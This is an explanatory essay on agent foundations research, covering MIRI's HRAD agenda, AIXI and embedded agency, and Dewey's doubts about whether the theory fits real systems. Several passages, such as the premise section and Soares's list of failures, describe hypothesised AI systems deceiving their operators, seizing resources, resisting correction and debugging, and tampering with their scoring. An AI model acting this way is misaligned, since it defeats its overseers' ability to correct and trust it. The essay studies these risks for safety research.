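# The case for agent foundations research that offers nothing to present AI systems

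## What agent foundations research studies

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that aims to develop a general theory of how agents reason, decide and pursue goals, including agents that are part of the world they reason about. Researchers in the field work mostly with mathematics and philosophy, and they do not expect their results to improve any AI system now in use. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018) wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he then led, was trying to clear up basic confusions and was not trying to make current systems more robust. Defenders of this research say it is worth funding and spending years on because people will need the theory before they build machines far more intelligent than themselves. Critics doubt that the theory will fit the machines people build.

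MIRI made agent foundations its main focus in 2013 and produced most of the early work, before it turned to other technical research and later to policy and public outreach. Independent researchers, a few academics and small groups such as Dovetail have since continued the work. The community was still small in 2026. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Iliad planned a March conference for about 35 people, the third in its series. ILIAD 2026, a broader August meeting on mathematical approaches to AI safety, was planned for 100 or more people and listed agent foundations as one of several topics.

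In this literature, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a chess program or a person. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, and alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its operators intend. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, used "aligned" more strictly, for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals, and they wanted a formal account of why anyone should be confident that it does. Their paper was MIRI's first technical research agenda. MIRI announced it in *Our New Technical Research Agenda Overview* (2014) and gave it its present title in 2016 to distinguish it from a second agenda.

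The agenda covers three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has, specifying a good goal, and keeping the agent open to correction when its designers have made mistakes. MIRI calls the work on reliability highly reliable agent design (HRAD), which aims at a complete and principled description of sound reasoning and decision-making. HRAD is the core of agent foundations, though some researchers now use the wider term more loosely. *What's Next for the Field of Agent Foundations*, for instance, applies it to conceptual and formal work on agency and intelligent behaviour in general, including "old-school MIRI-type" work.

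### An ideal agent outside its world

The problems that make up HRAD are easiest to see from the shortcomings of an earlier theory. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general-purpose agent. AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step AIXI outputs an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. AIXI does not know what environment it faces, so it considers every computer program that might be producing the responses. It throws out the programs that contradict what it has seen so far and weights the rest by simplicity: a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2 to the power −ℓ, so a 10-bit program counts about a thousand times as much as a 20-bit one. (The weighting goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in 1964.) AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, on the assumption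 that it will also choose well at every later step. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the rule for step k like this:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is best read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs q that output exactly these observations and rewards when run on a universal computer U with these actions as input. The bracket contains the rewards from now until the final step m. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs stand for picking the best action at each future step and averaging over what the environment might return.

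AIXI predicts very well. Its mixture of programs gives any sequence of events at least 2 to the power −ℓ times the probability that a given ℓ-bit program gives it. So if a short program of ℓ bits predicts the environment well, AIXI's total prediction error, measured in bits, can exceed that program's by at most ℓ. The guarantees about AIXI's actions are weaker, because the proofs assume the true environment is among the programs it considers.

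Nobody can build AIXI, because it needs unlimited computation and no computer program, however slow, can carry out its rule exactly. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, since a theorist can learn from a model that nobody will ever run. They object instead that AIXI is outside the world it reasons about. It considers only computable environments and is not itself computable, so none of its hypotheses describes a world that contains it. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who interacts with the game only through the screen and controller and doesn't have to consider whether something in the game will damage his brain. A robot's processor, by contrast, sits in the same room as everything else, runs on the same electricity, and may overheat.

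Demski and Garrabrant call an agent in the robot's position an embedded agent. It has no sharp boundary across which information and actions pass, it is smaller than its environment, it can reason about and improve itself, and it is made of the same kind of parts as everything around it. Embedded agency is the problem of understanding such agents as well as theorists already understand AIXI.

The most direct repair would be to let AIXI's programs explain its own actions as well as its observations. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this fails. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tested the assumption in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, using perhaps the simplest environment there is, in which the agent's reward is always its last action. They proved that for some sequences of actions, the probability that the repaired agent gives to the record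 of rewards shrinks to zero, while the original AIXI keeps it above a fixed positive value. But the proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and a standard rescaling of the probabilities allows the agent to learn any computable environment that has no randomness in it. The theory of even this simple repair is unfinished, since nobody knows whether the agent would ever choose one of these sequences of actions by itself.

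### Four problems inside the world

AIXI is assumed to be outside its environment and to have unlimited computation. Dropping these assumptions raises four questions, which Soares and Fallenstein made the research topics of HRAD.

An embedded agent has to form beliefs about a world that contains it, which the agenda calls the problem of realistic world-models. Solomonoff could treat every program as a possible environment, but an embedded agent should consider only environments in which it exists, and in 2014 nobody had formally defined that set. The agent is also too small to store a complete model of the world, so its hypotheses may not include the true one. If they don't, Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, loses many of its guarantees, and the agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever.

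Self-reference is another difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will look at the map and then build the road to prove it wrong. No amount of further information about the builders will make the map accurate. Defining goals raises a related difficulty. Suppose a designer wants a machine to produce as much diamond as possible and defines diamond as a certain arrangement of atoms. The machine then has to find those atoms in its own model of the world, which is much harder if the model follows quantum physics and contains nothing that looks like the designer's atoms.

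Agent foundations research also studies how an embedded agent should choose between actions. AIXI treats the world as a function, feeding in each possible action and comparing the outputs. An embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world, and the agent will take only one of the actions open to it, so it needs a way to work out what would have happened if it had taken another. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate the difficulty with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. Suppose a program plays against an exact copy of itself. Ordinary causal reasoning holds the copy's move fixed, which leads to betrayal. This is a mistake, because the copy will do whatever the program does, so the only possible outcomes are joint cooperation and joint betrayal.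 The harder problem is deciding what counts as a copy, since the opponent might run the same procedure in another programming language, or match the program's moves only 98% of the time.

An agent can go wrong even with no opponent, as in what researchers call the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants money may take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It looks for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". The agent will find the proof and take the $5. The first half of the statement is then true, and so is the second half, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this about itself. By Löb's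 theorem, a result in logic from 1955, whenever a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, the system can prove the statement. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds its proof and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant add that more thought will not correct the error, because it is stable.

An agent with limited computation faces logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it already knows but would take too long to compute. Soares and Fallenstein describe a box that contains a contraption of ramps and levers. A ball goes in at the top and comes out of one of two chutes. Someone may know every part of the contraption and still not know which chute the ball will come out of, because working it out would take too long. Standard probability theory cannot describe this uncertainty, because it assumes that anyone who knows the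 mechanism knows all its consequences. It follows from Gödel's work on incompleteness that no computable assignment of probabilities can respect all the consequences of a rich enough set of axioms. So an agent that starts with computable probabilities for mathematical statements and corrects them with each new proof is bound to have some of the logic wrong, and its beliefs oscillate wildly as the proofs come in. Logical induction, an algorithm that MIRI researchers published in 2016, was an early attempt at a better method.

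The remaining topic is trust in a successor smarter than oneself. A machine might reach superintelligence by rewriting itself or by building a better machine, and the outcome would then depend on how well the original judged its replacement. The original would have to judge it abstractly, because if it could work out in advance everything the replacement would do, the replacement would not be any smarter. Soares and Fallenstein call this kind of judgment Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge, who stressed how hard it is for people to predict minds smarter than their own. An everyday example is a driver on the way to a new city, who plans the route but leaves her individual footsteps to her later self.

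A machine deciding whether to trust its successor would naturally argue that the successor reasons as it does, that its own reasoning is sound, and that the successor's reasoning is therefore sound. In formal logic this argument leads to contradiction, again for reasons that go back to Gödel. Agents that trust their future selves for no reason avoid the contradiction, but they can put off a task forever, always confident that they will do it later. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that many of the same obstacles had already reappeared in early probabilistic logics, in reply to the suspicion that they are an artefact of formal logic and would not affect a machine that reasons with probabilities.

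*Embedded Agency* regroups these topics. Decision theory remains a separate topic, logical uncertainty becomes part of world-modelling, and Vingean reflection joins the problems of goal specification and correction under "robust delegation". Demski and Garrabrant also make a separate topic of subsystem alignment, the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working against the whole. For example, an agent that wants to save the world might set up a part of itself that cares only about raising money, and that part might propose lucrative plans that wreck the world. An agent can also create a conflicting part by accident, if it searches a very large number of possible programs for one that works well and the program it selects has aims of its own.

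### Concepts and theorems instead of tools

MIRI called the goal of this research deconfusion, which means making a vague concept clear enough to reason about without contradiction, before any application. Soares described it as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is infinity. At ten, he wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. He writes that the best mathematicians of 1700 were just as confused. Though not their equal as a mathematician, he was no longer confused by twenty, because others had since worked out coherent concepts that he could learn.

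This kind of research produces definitions, proofs, and demonstrations that some attractive idea cannot work. Soares wrote that solutions to the agenda's problems would not directly tell anyone how to build an aligned machine, but would give later developers a clear view of what they were trying to do. Demski and Garrabrant worry that the basic concepts of agency break down once the agent is part of the world, and that developers may still be using those concepts when they build something powerful. They do not picture a future AI system failing because it is "bad at counterfactuals", and in most cases they do not link a research problem directly to a particular accident. According to *Deconfusion*, a short wiki page from Dovetail, researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should be definable but have not yet managed to define them.

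Most alignment research is now empirical, unlike agent foundations, and involves training, testing and inspecting existing AI systems. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, describes one such line of work, pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers read or adjust a model's internal signals, for example to detect hidden goals, and look for an immediate, measurable effect. If the method fails, they can find out by running it. Demski and Garrabrant liken the difference to that between engineering and science, with agent foundations on the side of science, though it makes unusually little use of experiment for a science. A proof can show that a theorem follows from a definition of an agent, but not that the definition fits any real agent. Alex Altair, an independent researcher in the field, defends this way of working in *Agent Foundations: Not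 Really Math, Not Really Science* by comparing it with the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had the right definition of computation, they could make progress on important questions without checking back with the physical world. Researchers are still looking for the right definition of agency.

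## The case that a theory of agency must come first

Soares and Fallenstein conceded in MIRI's agenda that engineers have often built something first and worked out the theory later. They thought this order too dangerous where mistakes can cost lives, and superintelligence was their extreme case. On this view, trial and error will not be enough, so people need the basic theory of agency before they build very powerful AI.

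### The argument and Soares's corrections

Outsiders have found the argument hard to pin down. Daniel Dewey led work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that had funded MIRI. He wrote in 2017 that he and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write out detailed versions. They found these unpersuasive and doubted that they captured what MIRI thought, so Dewey fell back on a simple one:

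1. Advanced AI will have a huge impact on the world, and with many plausible systems nobody will be able to intervene once the system is capable enough.
2. If designers have no satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, they will probably make many mistakes in designing it.
3. Even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI system are likely to make it catastrophically misaligned.
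4. So designers without such an account will probably make enough mistakes to cause a catastrophe. They should first understand what they are doing, starting with an account of sound reasoning and decision-making.

The premise that nobody will be able to intervene rests on the observation that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Soares and Fallenstein therefore expected a superintelligent system, by default, to have an incentive to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators, and resist attempts to change or debug it. An engineer who finds a fault in a bridge can close the bridge and repair it, but operators could not do the same with a system that works against its own repair.

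The premises don't describe any particular accident, and Dewey read the argument as a case for basic science that would help people avoid problems nobody has thought of yet. He accepted much of it, though he doubted that the theory would apply to real AI systems. The premises also don't quite establish the conclusion on their own, because someone who accepts them all could still hope to find a method of alignment that works without a full account of reasoning. Dewey understood MIRI's leaders to put some probability on such a method being found, but they knew of none.

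Soares replied that this was a decent summary, and then reworded the premise about minor mistakes. He meant choices that look small when developers make them early on but later make the system extremely hard to align. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the C programming language, who marked the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the front. A program that copies such text keeps going until it reaches the zero, and if the text is longer than the space set aside for it, the program may overwrite whatever comes next in memory. Attackers were still exploiting this decades later, when much software depended on the convention.

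Any large piece of software has plenty of trivial flaws, and Soares didn't think advanced AI needed bug-free code or a proof of safety to be worth running. He thought even a serious flaw would most likely just stop the system from working, or might leave it so plainly misaligned that its developers would know not to release it. If a safety-conscious team's project failed, he thought the likely reason would be either that the team got stuck before building advanced AI at all, or that it saw its system was misaligned and couldn't correct it in a reasonable time.

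He also put less weight than Dewey on unforeseen problems, because MIRI already expected several kinds of failure. A system might choose extreme solutions its designers never considered. It might pursue a measure that tracks what they want while the system is weak but stops tracking it once the system is strong. It might also have a reason to mislead its programmers, if their false beliefs would help it reach its goal. Soares thought that a basic understanding of topics such as counterfactual reasoning would help people understand advanced systems in general, and so make all of these failures easier to deal with.

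Soares's version is easier to believe than Dewey's because it doesn't assume that a single mistake would end in disaster. In his version, developers notice that something is wrong but can't fix the cause, so the argument depends on their being unable to wait, or on someone less careful going ahead. Because Soares expected the theory to help in a general way, it is hard to say what evidence would count against him.

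### Reasoning that designers do not understand

According to MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor had just written up the key motivations for HRAD. To explain why designers would lack an account of how their own system reasons, she distinguishes top-level reasoning from subsystem reasoning. Top-level reasoning is reasoning that a system does in a way its designers understand. Subsystem reasoning is any reasoning that the top level produces but the designers do not understand as an algorithm.

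AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Its designers understood how it searched through possible moves, how it practised against itself, and how training adjusted its neural network, but not how the trained network picked out promising moves. Taylor thought the parts they understood explained most of AlphaGo's performance. By her definition, a present-day language model does most of its reasoning in a subsystem, since its developers understand the training procedure far better than the network it produces.

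Taylor expected the first AI systems that can affect the world decisively to be good at choosing actions by predicting their consequences. Ordinary AI development would not produce this skill at the top level, because nobody has a theory of it even in principle, and theory usually lags behind practice. The skill would therefore arise in a subsystem, with an effectively random goal that the system would pursue against human interests.

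She illustrated this with a system that learns to play video games by breeding programs, keeping those that score well and combining them into new ones. The designers understand the breeding process, but given enough computation, the programs it produces may become much better at reasoning than the process itself. What the system does will then depend on those programs.

Developers might escape this outcome in several ways. They could do the long-range planning themselves and use AI only as a tool, though they would probably be less effective than a rival who let the AI plan. They could hope that top-level methods remain dominant, as in AlphaGo, whose search handles a small part of logical uncertainty even though nobody had a full theory of it. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, was working on a way to align systems whose best reasoning takes place in a subsystem. HRAD researchers hoped instead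 to discover a simple core of good reasoning and have people build AI around it, where the designers could see it.

In reply to Taylor, Soares wrote that he would be considerably less worried if developers had to understand good reasoning before they could build a highly capable system. He expected that they could build one without that understanding, and that it would be much harder to align. This is why defenders of agent foundations research don't leave the theory of good reasoning to companies that want better AI.

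Taylor did not claim that HRAD would solve alignment, since someone would still have to direct the reasoning at the right objective. She also wrote that nobody had clearly argued for studying MIRI's particular topics, such as decision theory, over other ways of studying good reasoning. The choice rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to spell out. So even a reader who accepts her whole account of the danger has, so far, only a weak reason to think HRAD's four problems are the right response.

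### Why defenders expect no near-term payoff

In *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 post for MIRI, Soares wrote that developers must test a smarter-than-human system extensively but cannot rely on tests alone. His example was a genetic algorithm that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used in 2002 to design a circuit to produce an oscillating signal. One design did not use the capacitors, which are essential in the oscillators that people design. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. If Bird and Layzell had run the algorithm on a simulated board with only the features they thought relevant, they would never have learned that this could happen. Soares expected a much more powerful search to find many more unforeseen solutions of this kind.

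The oscillator is good evidence that tests can miss whatever the testers left out. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because Bird and Layzell found out what had happened and nobody was hurt. The theory-first case also requires that some failures stay hidden until a system is powerful enough for them to do great harm.

Several of the failures that Soares listed would appear only in more capable systems. A program cannot set out to mislead its programmers until it can model what they believe, and a flawed measure of success may serve well until a system is strong enough to exploit the flaw. Until then, developers cannot observe these failures, and solving them would not improve current products. Altair wrote in *Agent Foundations* in 2025 that he could not usefully experiment on existing models because they did not display the phenomenon he wanted to understand. He was judging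 the models of the time. If later systems show the failures that defenders fear, researchers will be able to test their theories on those systems, and the work will have a near-term use.

MIRI's criteria for choosing problems also made quick practical benefits unlikely. Soares looked for problems that people could make progress on now, that ordinary AI research would probably not solve, and that nobody could safely hand over to a machine. Companies already have a reason to work on whatever would improve their current products, so when MIRI excluded problems that ordinary research would solve, it also excluded most of those with early benefits.

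To find candidates, Soares asked what people would still be unable to do if the challenge were far simpler. Suppose an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. A programmer with unlimited computing power could already get high scores by running a limited version of AIXI. But if the box can be broken, the best plan may be to open it and alter the scoring.

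Unlimited computing power does not help in the same way with the diamond-making machine, which would have to look inside its predictions to see how much diamond each one contained. AIXI can run its hypotheses and read their output, but it cannot find carbon atoms in them. A supervisor could press a reward button whenever the system did something useful for making diamond, but that would turn the task back into getting a high score. MIRI did not think a reward signal controlled by a much less intelligent person would always be enough to make a highly intelligent system behave correctly.

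Soares concluded that most AI research makes practical what people already know how to do in principle, while MIRI worked on problems that nobody knew how to solve even in principle. An answer to such a problem is a concept, or an algorithm that no computer could run, and other people might need decades to turn it into something useful. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that their work might turn out to be irrelevant because they were starting so early, but they thought it riskier to make no preparations.

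### The rocket analogy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, tried to explain the lack of a link between its theorems and real AI systems in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. Its characters live in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of orbits. Beth works at a mathematical institute that wants to find out how to get a rocket to the Moon. Alfonso thinks pilots can point the rocket at the Moon and steer as they go.

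Beth's colleagues spend much of their time trying to work out how to fire an imaginary cannonball so that it circles a perfectly round, airless Earth forever. Alfonso objects that nobody will get to the Moon by cannon, and Beth agrees. She studies cannonballs because people have been calculating their paths since the sixteenth century, so she can say exactly how a given shot would fail. Her mathematics for realistic rockets is so poor that she couldn't prove one won't fly round the Earth in a square. Anyone who knew how to land on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, and it alarms her that nobody can solve it.

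Yudkowsky named Beth's research topics "tiling positions" and "logical undiscreteness" as jokes about MIRI's work on tiling agents (agents that can trust their successors) and logical uncertainty. Alfonso keeps looking for the part of a future rocket that the mathematics will improve. Beth replies that he is drawing "much too straight a line" between her work and real designs. She wants people to become less confused, so that one day somebody can plan the flight.

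Alfonso also suspects Beth of wanting mathematical certainty about a physical machine. She says no theorem can give her that. But if she could prove that a rocket would reach the Moon in a perfect vacuum, engineers might add steering jets and have some chance of getting there. If they just point the nose at the Moon, she puts the chance of arriving at roughly zero.

Alfonso's plan to steer with fins stands for the hope that developers can watch an AI system and correct it as they go. Beth worries that fins may stop working once the rocket is high enough, as they would, because they need air to push against. Yet they would still pass every test that Alfonso could run near the ground. Defenders of agent foundations research have the same worry about methods that work on present AI systems.

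The dialogue clearly states MIRI's position, but it isn't evidence for it. Readers already know that orbits follow a few simple laws and that Beth is right. Critics of MIRI doubt that good reasoning has laws of this kind, and a story about rockets can't settle that. Yudkowsky leaves room for this doubt by having Beth say that a solution to the cannonball problem might reveal something fundamental but might not, because it is hard to know in advance which questions are important.

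### Four justifications

Defenders of the research agree that it matters, but agree less on how it would help. Rice and Manheim (2022) reviewed the published and informal arguments, consulted people who had taken a position, and distinguished four justifications in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*. Rice had begun sorting the arguments two years earlier in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux* (riceissa, 2020).

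| Justification | What the research would provide | What has to be true | If nobody finishes the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Useful insights into some safety topics | The insights do more good than any harm from speeding up AI | It survives |
| Deconfusion | A clearer understanding of agency, with or without an exact theory | Alignment is hopeless while people are this confused, and an inexact understanding is enough to guide work on real systems | It survives if partial clarity is enough |
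| Precise specification | A theory exact enough for people to build at least one aligned agent from the ground up | An exact theory exists, and developers can turn it into a practical system before others build something dangerous | It fails, though the work may still reduce confusion |
| Prediction | A theory exact enough for people to predict roughly what any agent will do | An exact theory exists and covers systems that people built without it | It fails in its full form, though a partial theory might cover some kinds of agent |

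Incidental utility is the easiest case to defend because it doesn't require showing that HRAD is better than other research. Wei Dai, for example, has argued that decision theory can help people understand how AI systems might fail by making decisions in flawed ways. But he has also warned that the research might speed up AI in general, and cited this as a reason for giving up his own work on decision theory.

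The other justifications come with a much stronger claim, that HRAD is the most important kind of alignment research and that alignment is impossible without it. A defender of this claim has to show that HRAD will work and that other lines of safety research are unlikely to succeed. Rice and Manheim include the second condition in their summary of the logic, along with the condition that AI safety matters at all.

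Deconfusion is the justification that MIRI's researchers give most often. Demski, for instance, worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and because AI safety seemed fairly hopeless to him while people were so confused about agency. He did not believe there was one true theory of rationality to be found. Yudkowsky expected any technique usable in a safe AI to have a very simple core, perhaps three paragraphs long, however hard it had been to find. On this view, most of a finished theory would never be used in a real system, so it would matter less if nobody finished it.

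Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that this understanding is too indirectly related to the systems people will build. Results about ideal agents would have to improve people's understanding of machine learning, which would then have to improve the advanced system eventually built. An inexact theory might still be useful after one such step but not two. Shah accepted that some deconfusion is valuable, such as correcting the idea that people could always just unplug a dangerous AI, because this is directly about the systems in question. Richard Ngo, another researcher, was keen on deconfusion but wanted it to draw more on cognitive science and less on mathematics and logic.

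The difference between precise specification and prediction is easiest to see in logical notation. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how the advanced AI system x will act. Precise specification requires a theory that makes the statement on the left true, and prediction requires one that makes the statement on the right true:

$$\exists x\,P(x) \qquad\qquad \forall x\,P(x)$$

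The left-hand statement means that at least one such system exists. The right-hand one means that every advanced system is like this, including those that companies produce by methods nobody understands. Demski has said he expects people to be able to build agents from the ground up at some point, which fits precise specification, though he did not say he was working on this. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for prediction, but they did find an independent researcher, John Wentworth, who was working towards it. He compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, the physics of large numbers of particles. In principle physicists could calculate the behaviour of a gas from quantum mechanics, but in practice they can predict very little of interest that way.

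Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories for alignment, thought prediction was too ambitious. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has it or none does. Researchers would therefore have to place some limits on how the agent works. The theorem concerns exact answers about all programs, so it does not rule out the rough predictions about agents that Wentworth wants, but it does mean that a theory of "arbitrary" agents has to leave some programs out.

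In a comment on the post by riceissa, Kosoy also described what theorists could offer if they ran out of time. The best result would be a mathematical definition of alignment and a practical algorithm, with either a proof that the algorithm is aligned or evidence as solid as cryptographers have for their codes. Failing that, theorists might prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned and then argue informally that a practical one resembles it. Machine learning has a precedent for this. Q-learning, a method of learning by reward, is guaranteed to reach the best policy, and people modelled deep Q-learning on it, which was far more useful but had no known guarantee. With less time still, theorists might provide rigorous models of all the ways an AI system can fail, which developers could use to argue that their algorithm avoids each failure.

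Kosoy's list makes an unfinished theory look more useful than it does in the all-or-nothing versions of the argument. But she was describing theory about the system that developers will build. Shah agreed that her plans were promising for this reason, but doubted that HRAD contributed directly to any of them. Kosoy answered that some of HRAD's topics were relevant to her programme because, for example, human values probably concern a world that includes the people who hold them.

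### What the historical examples can show

Soares supported the theory-first case with examples of people who worked out the theory of a technology before anyone could build it. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that can carry out any computation, and Alonzo Church reached an equivalent definition of computation by a different method. ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, did not run until 1945.

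In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay to show that a supposed chess-playing machine had a man hidden inside it. He was right about the man, but one of his reasons was that no machine could play chess. He argued that a calculating machine can only take steps that follow necessarily from the last, and that chess moves don't follow this way. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play, by treating the possible moves and replies as a branching tree and working back from the outcomes. The chess computer Deep Blue won a game against the world champion in 1996 and a match in 1997. The whole tree was far too large for it to search, but its designers relied on Shannon's concepts. Soares argues in MIRI's post that a programmer who understood chess no better than Poe would not have been ready to write a practical program.

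He also cited probability, which puzzled philosophers and mathematicians for centuries until Andrey Kolmogorov gave it secure foundations in 1933. This example partly works against him, because insurers were already using probability to set their prices in the eighteenth century, while its foundations were still in dispute.

The steam engine is a clearer example of practice coming before theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his major improvement in 1769. In 1824, Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of how much work an engine can get from heat. People had been building engines for more than a century by then, so Carnot had existing engines to think about when he developed his theory.

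Altair argues in *Agent Foundations* that theorists can sometimes start much earlier than they do. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical general-purpose computer in the 1830s but never built it. Altair thinks people in Babbage's day could have come to understand computation without inventing the transistor, if they had decided that saving the world required it. He doesn't think Archimedes could have, because nothing in his life would have pointed him towards a computing machine. Altair believes today's researchers have seen enough of agents to be in the same position as Babbage's contemporaries.

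No one can test the claim about Babbage's day, because nobody tried at the time. Poe knew of Babbage's calculating machine and was still badly wrong about what machines could do, but one essayist's mistake is weak evidence of what a determined group of mathematicians could have done. Babbage's own design shows that an inventor could get remarkably far without the general theory, which came a century later.

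Altair also wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Commenters on the essay disputed this. As they recalled it, Turing was trying to settle a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which mathematical statements are provable, and his definition turned out to be useful for other things. If they are right, Turing's work is an example of useful theory arriving early, but not of people deliberately developing theory because they foresaw a need for it, which is what agent foundations researchers are trying to do.

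Another commenter pointed out that people remember the mathematics that became useful and forget the much larger amount that never did. A defender replied that most experiments also come to nothing, and that a few successes may be valuable enough to justify many failures. Both points are fair, but neither gives a success rate. To estimate one, somebody would have to list attempts to develop foundations for a future technology, chosen without regard to outcome, and count how many succeeded in time. Soares wrote that people have had "reasonable success" at this with enough effort, but he named only successes. The steam engine is no more representative, since it is just as easy to choose after the fact.

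The examples show that useful theory can precede a technology by years or decades, so it would be wrong to dismiss agent foundations merely because its subject doesn't exist yet. They don't show that agency is as easy to define as computation was. They also don't show that theory has to come first, since nobody needed Turing's definition to prevent a catastrophe. The steam engine is a counterexample only to the broad claim that people can't build a powerful technology before understanding it. Boilers exploded and killed people, and engineers studied the wreckage and built better ones. Dewey's first premise is that engineers may not get to learn from failures this way with advanced AI, and the historical examples provide no evidence either way.

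## The case that the theory will not fit real AI systems

Dewey found AIXI and the other existing theories of ideal reasoning unsatisfying, mostly for the same reasons MIRI did. He also thought people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if nobody could describe what it was doing well enough to be confident it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would supply that description, because a theory of good reasoning could be correct and complete and still have little to do with the systems companies build.

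### Dewey's doubts about fit

Dewey understood HRAD as a search for complete axiomatic descriptions, which are sets of axioms that fully cover some aspect of reasoning, such as how to learn from evidence. Theorists choose the axioms because they are desirable in themselves or have desirable consequences.

Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used the kind of description HRAD is meant to produce to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system, or to design a system that avoided one. His main evidence was AIXI and Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which are very close to that kind of description but did not seem to have helped anyone with a real system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but MIRI was claiming much more for HRAD than inspiration. Dewey acknowledged that perhaps nobody had tried hard enough, and he thought serious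 attempts were most likely to change his mind. He also expected that if HRAD was going to fit advanced systems, some of its early results would already fit present ones, especially if the two kinds of system turned out to be similar.

Neural networks made the theory seem a worse fit for real AI systems. Dewey gathered from the literature and from talking to researchers that it would be extremely difficult to relate the leading AI systems to complete axiomatic descriptions. Researchers who had tried to describe modern machine learning this way had generally learned less about their systems than others had from experiments and different kinds of theory.

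An exact description may also require far more computation than any practical system can perform, as AIXI does. Developers would then have to approximate it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the original attractive, as deep Q-learning lacks Q-learning's guarantee. Dewey called this outcome plausible but had gathered no evidence about it.

His remaining worry was that HRAD's concepts might be the wrong ones. A recurrent neural network, for example, reads a sequence one item at a time and learns to predict what comes next. A theorist might be able to describe it as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but that description could be true and still not help anyone understand how the network works or when it will fail.

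Soares replied that AIXI had little influence because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as favouring simple hypotheses and searching through a tree of moves. He thought Bayesian probability was a better precedent. Researchers use it to justify machine learning methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be similarly useful. Bayesian probability is a fair example of useful basic theory, but a precedent for something smaller than HRAD. A researcher can use Bayes' rule to design one part of a system without a complete description of how an agent should reason, and Dewey's doubts were about the complete description.

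### From 25% to 10%

Considering only how well the theory would fit, Dewey thought there was about a 25% chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI. Much of that 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would not look much like the machine learning of 2017. If advanced AI arrived soon, he expected it to look similar, in which case HRAD would be less likely to apply. He put question marks on some of his estimates and warned that parts of his argument would probably turn out to be wrong.

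Dewey lowered his estimate to about 20% because few AI researchers supported HRAD, even among those who had thought carefully about the risks. The experts who reviewed some of MIRI's papers in 2016 had mostly been unenthusiastic. He considered whether MIRI was simply bad at communicating with academics. Its decision theory had won few supporters among philosophers, though he believed it was a significant advance in philosophy, largely on the word of a very small number of philosophers who had studied it seriously. But he knew of no comparable group of AI experts who had studied HRAD and been impressed. AI researchers had also taken an interest in other problems that MIRI proposed, such as specifying values, so they weren't just ignoring MIRI.

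Dewey's 20% is the chance he gave that HRAD would significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI could first be built, if HRAD reached a high level of maturity and people did little other alignment research. But people do plenty of other alignment research, and Dewey was about 75% confident that some of it was more promising. If that research succeeded, he thought HRAD would have little left to add. He therefore lowered his estimate to about 10%, the figure he considered relevant to decisions. Multiplying 20% by the remaining 25% would give only 5%. He didn't explain the difference, but a mature theory might still help in some cases where the other research also succeeded.

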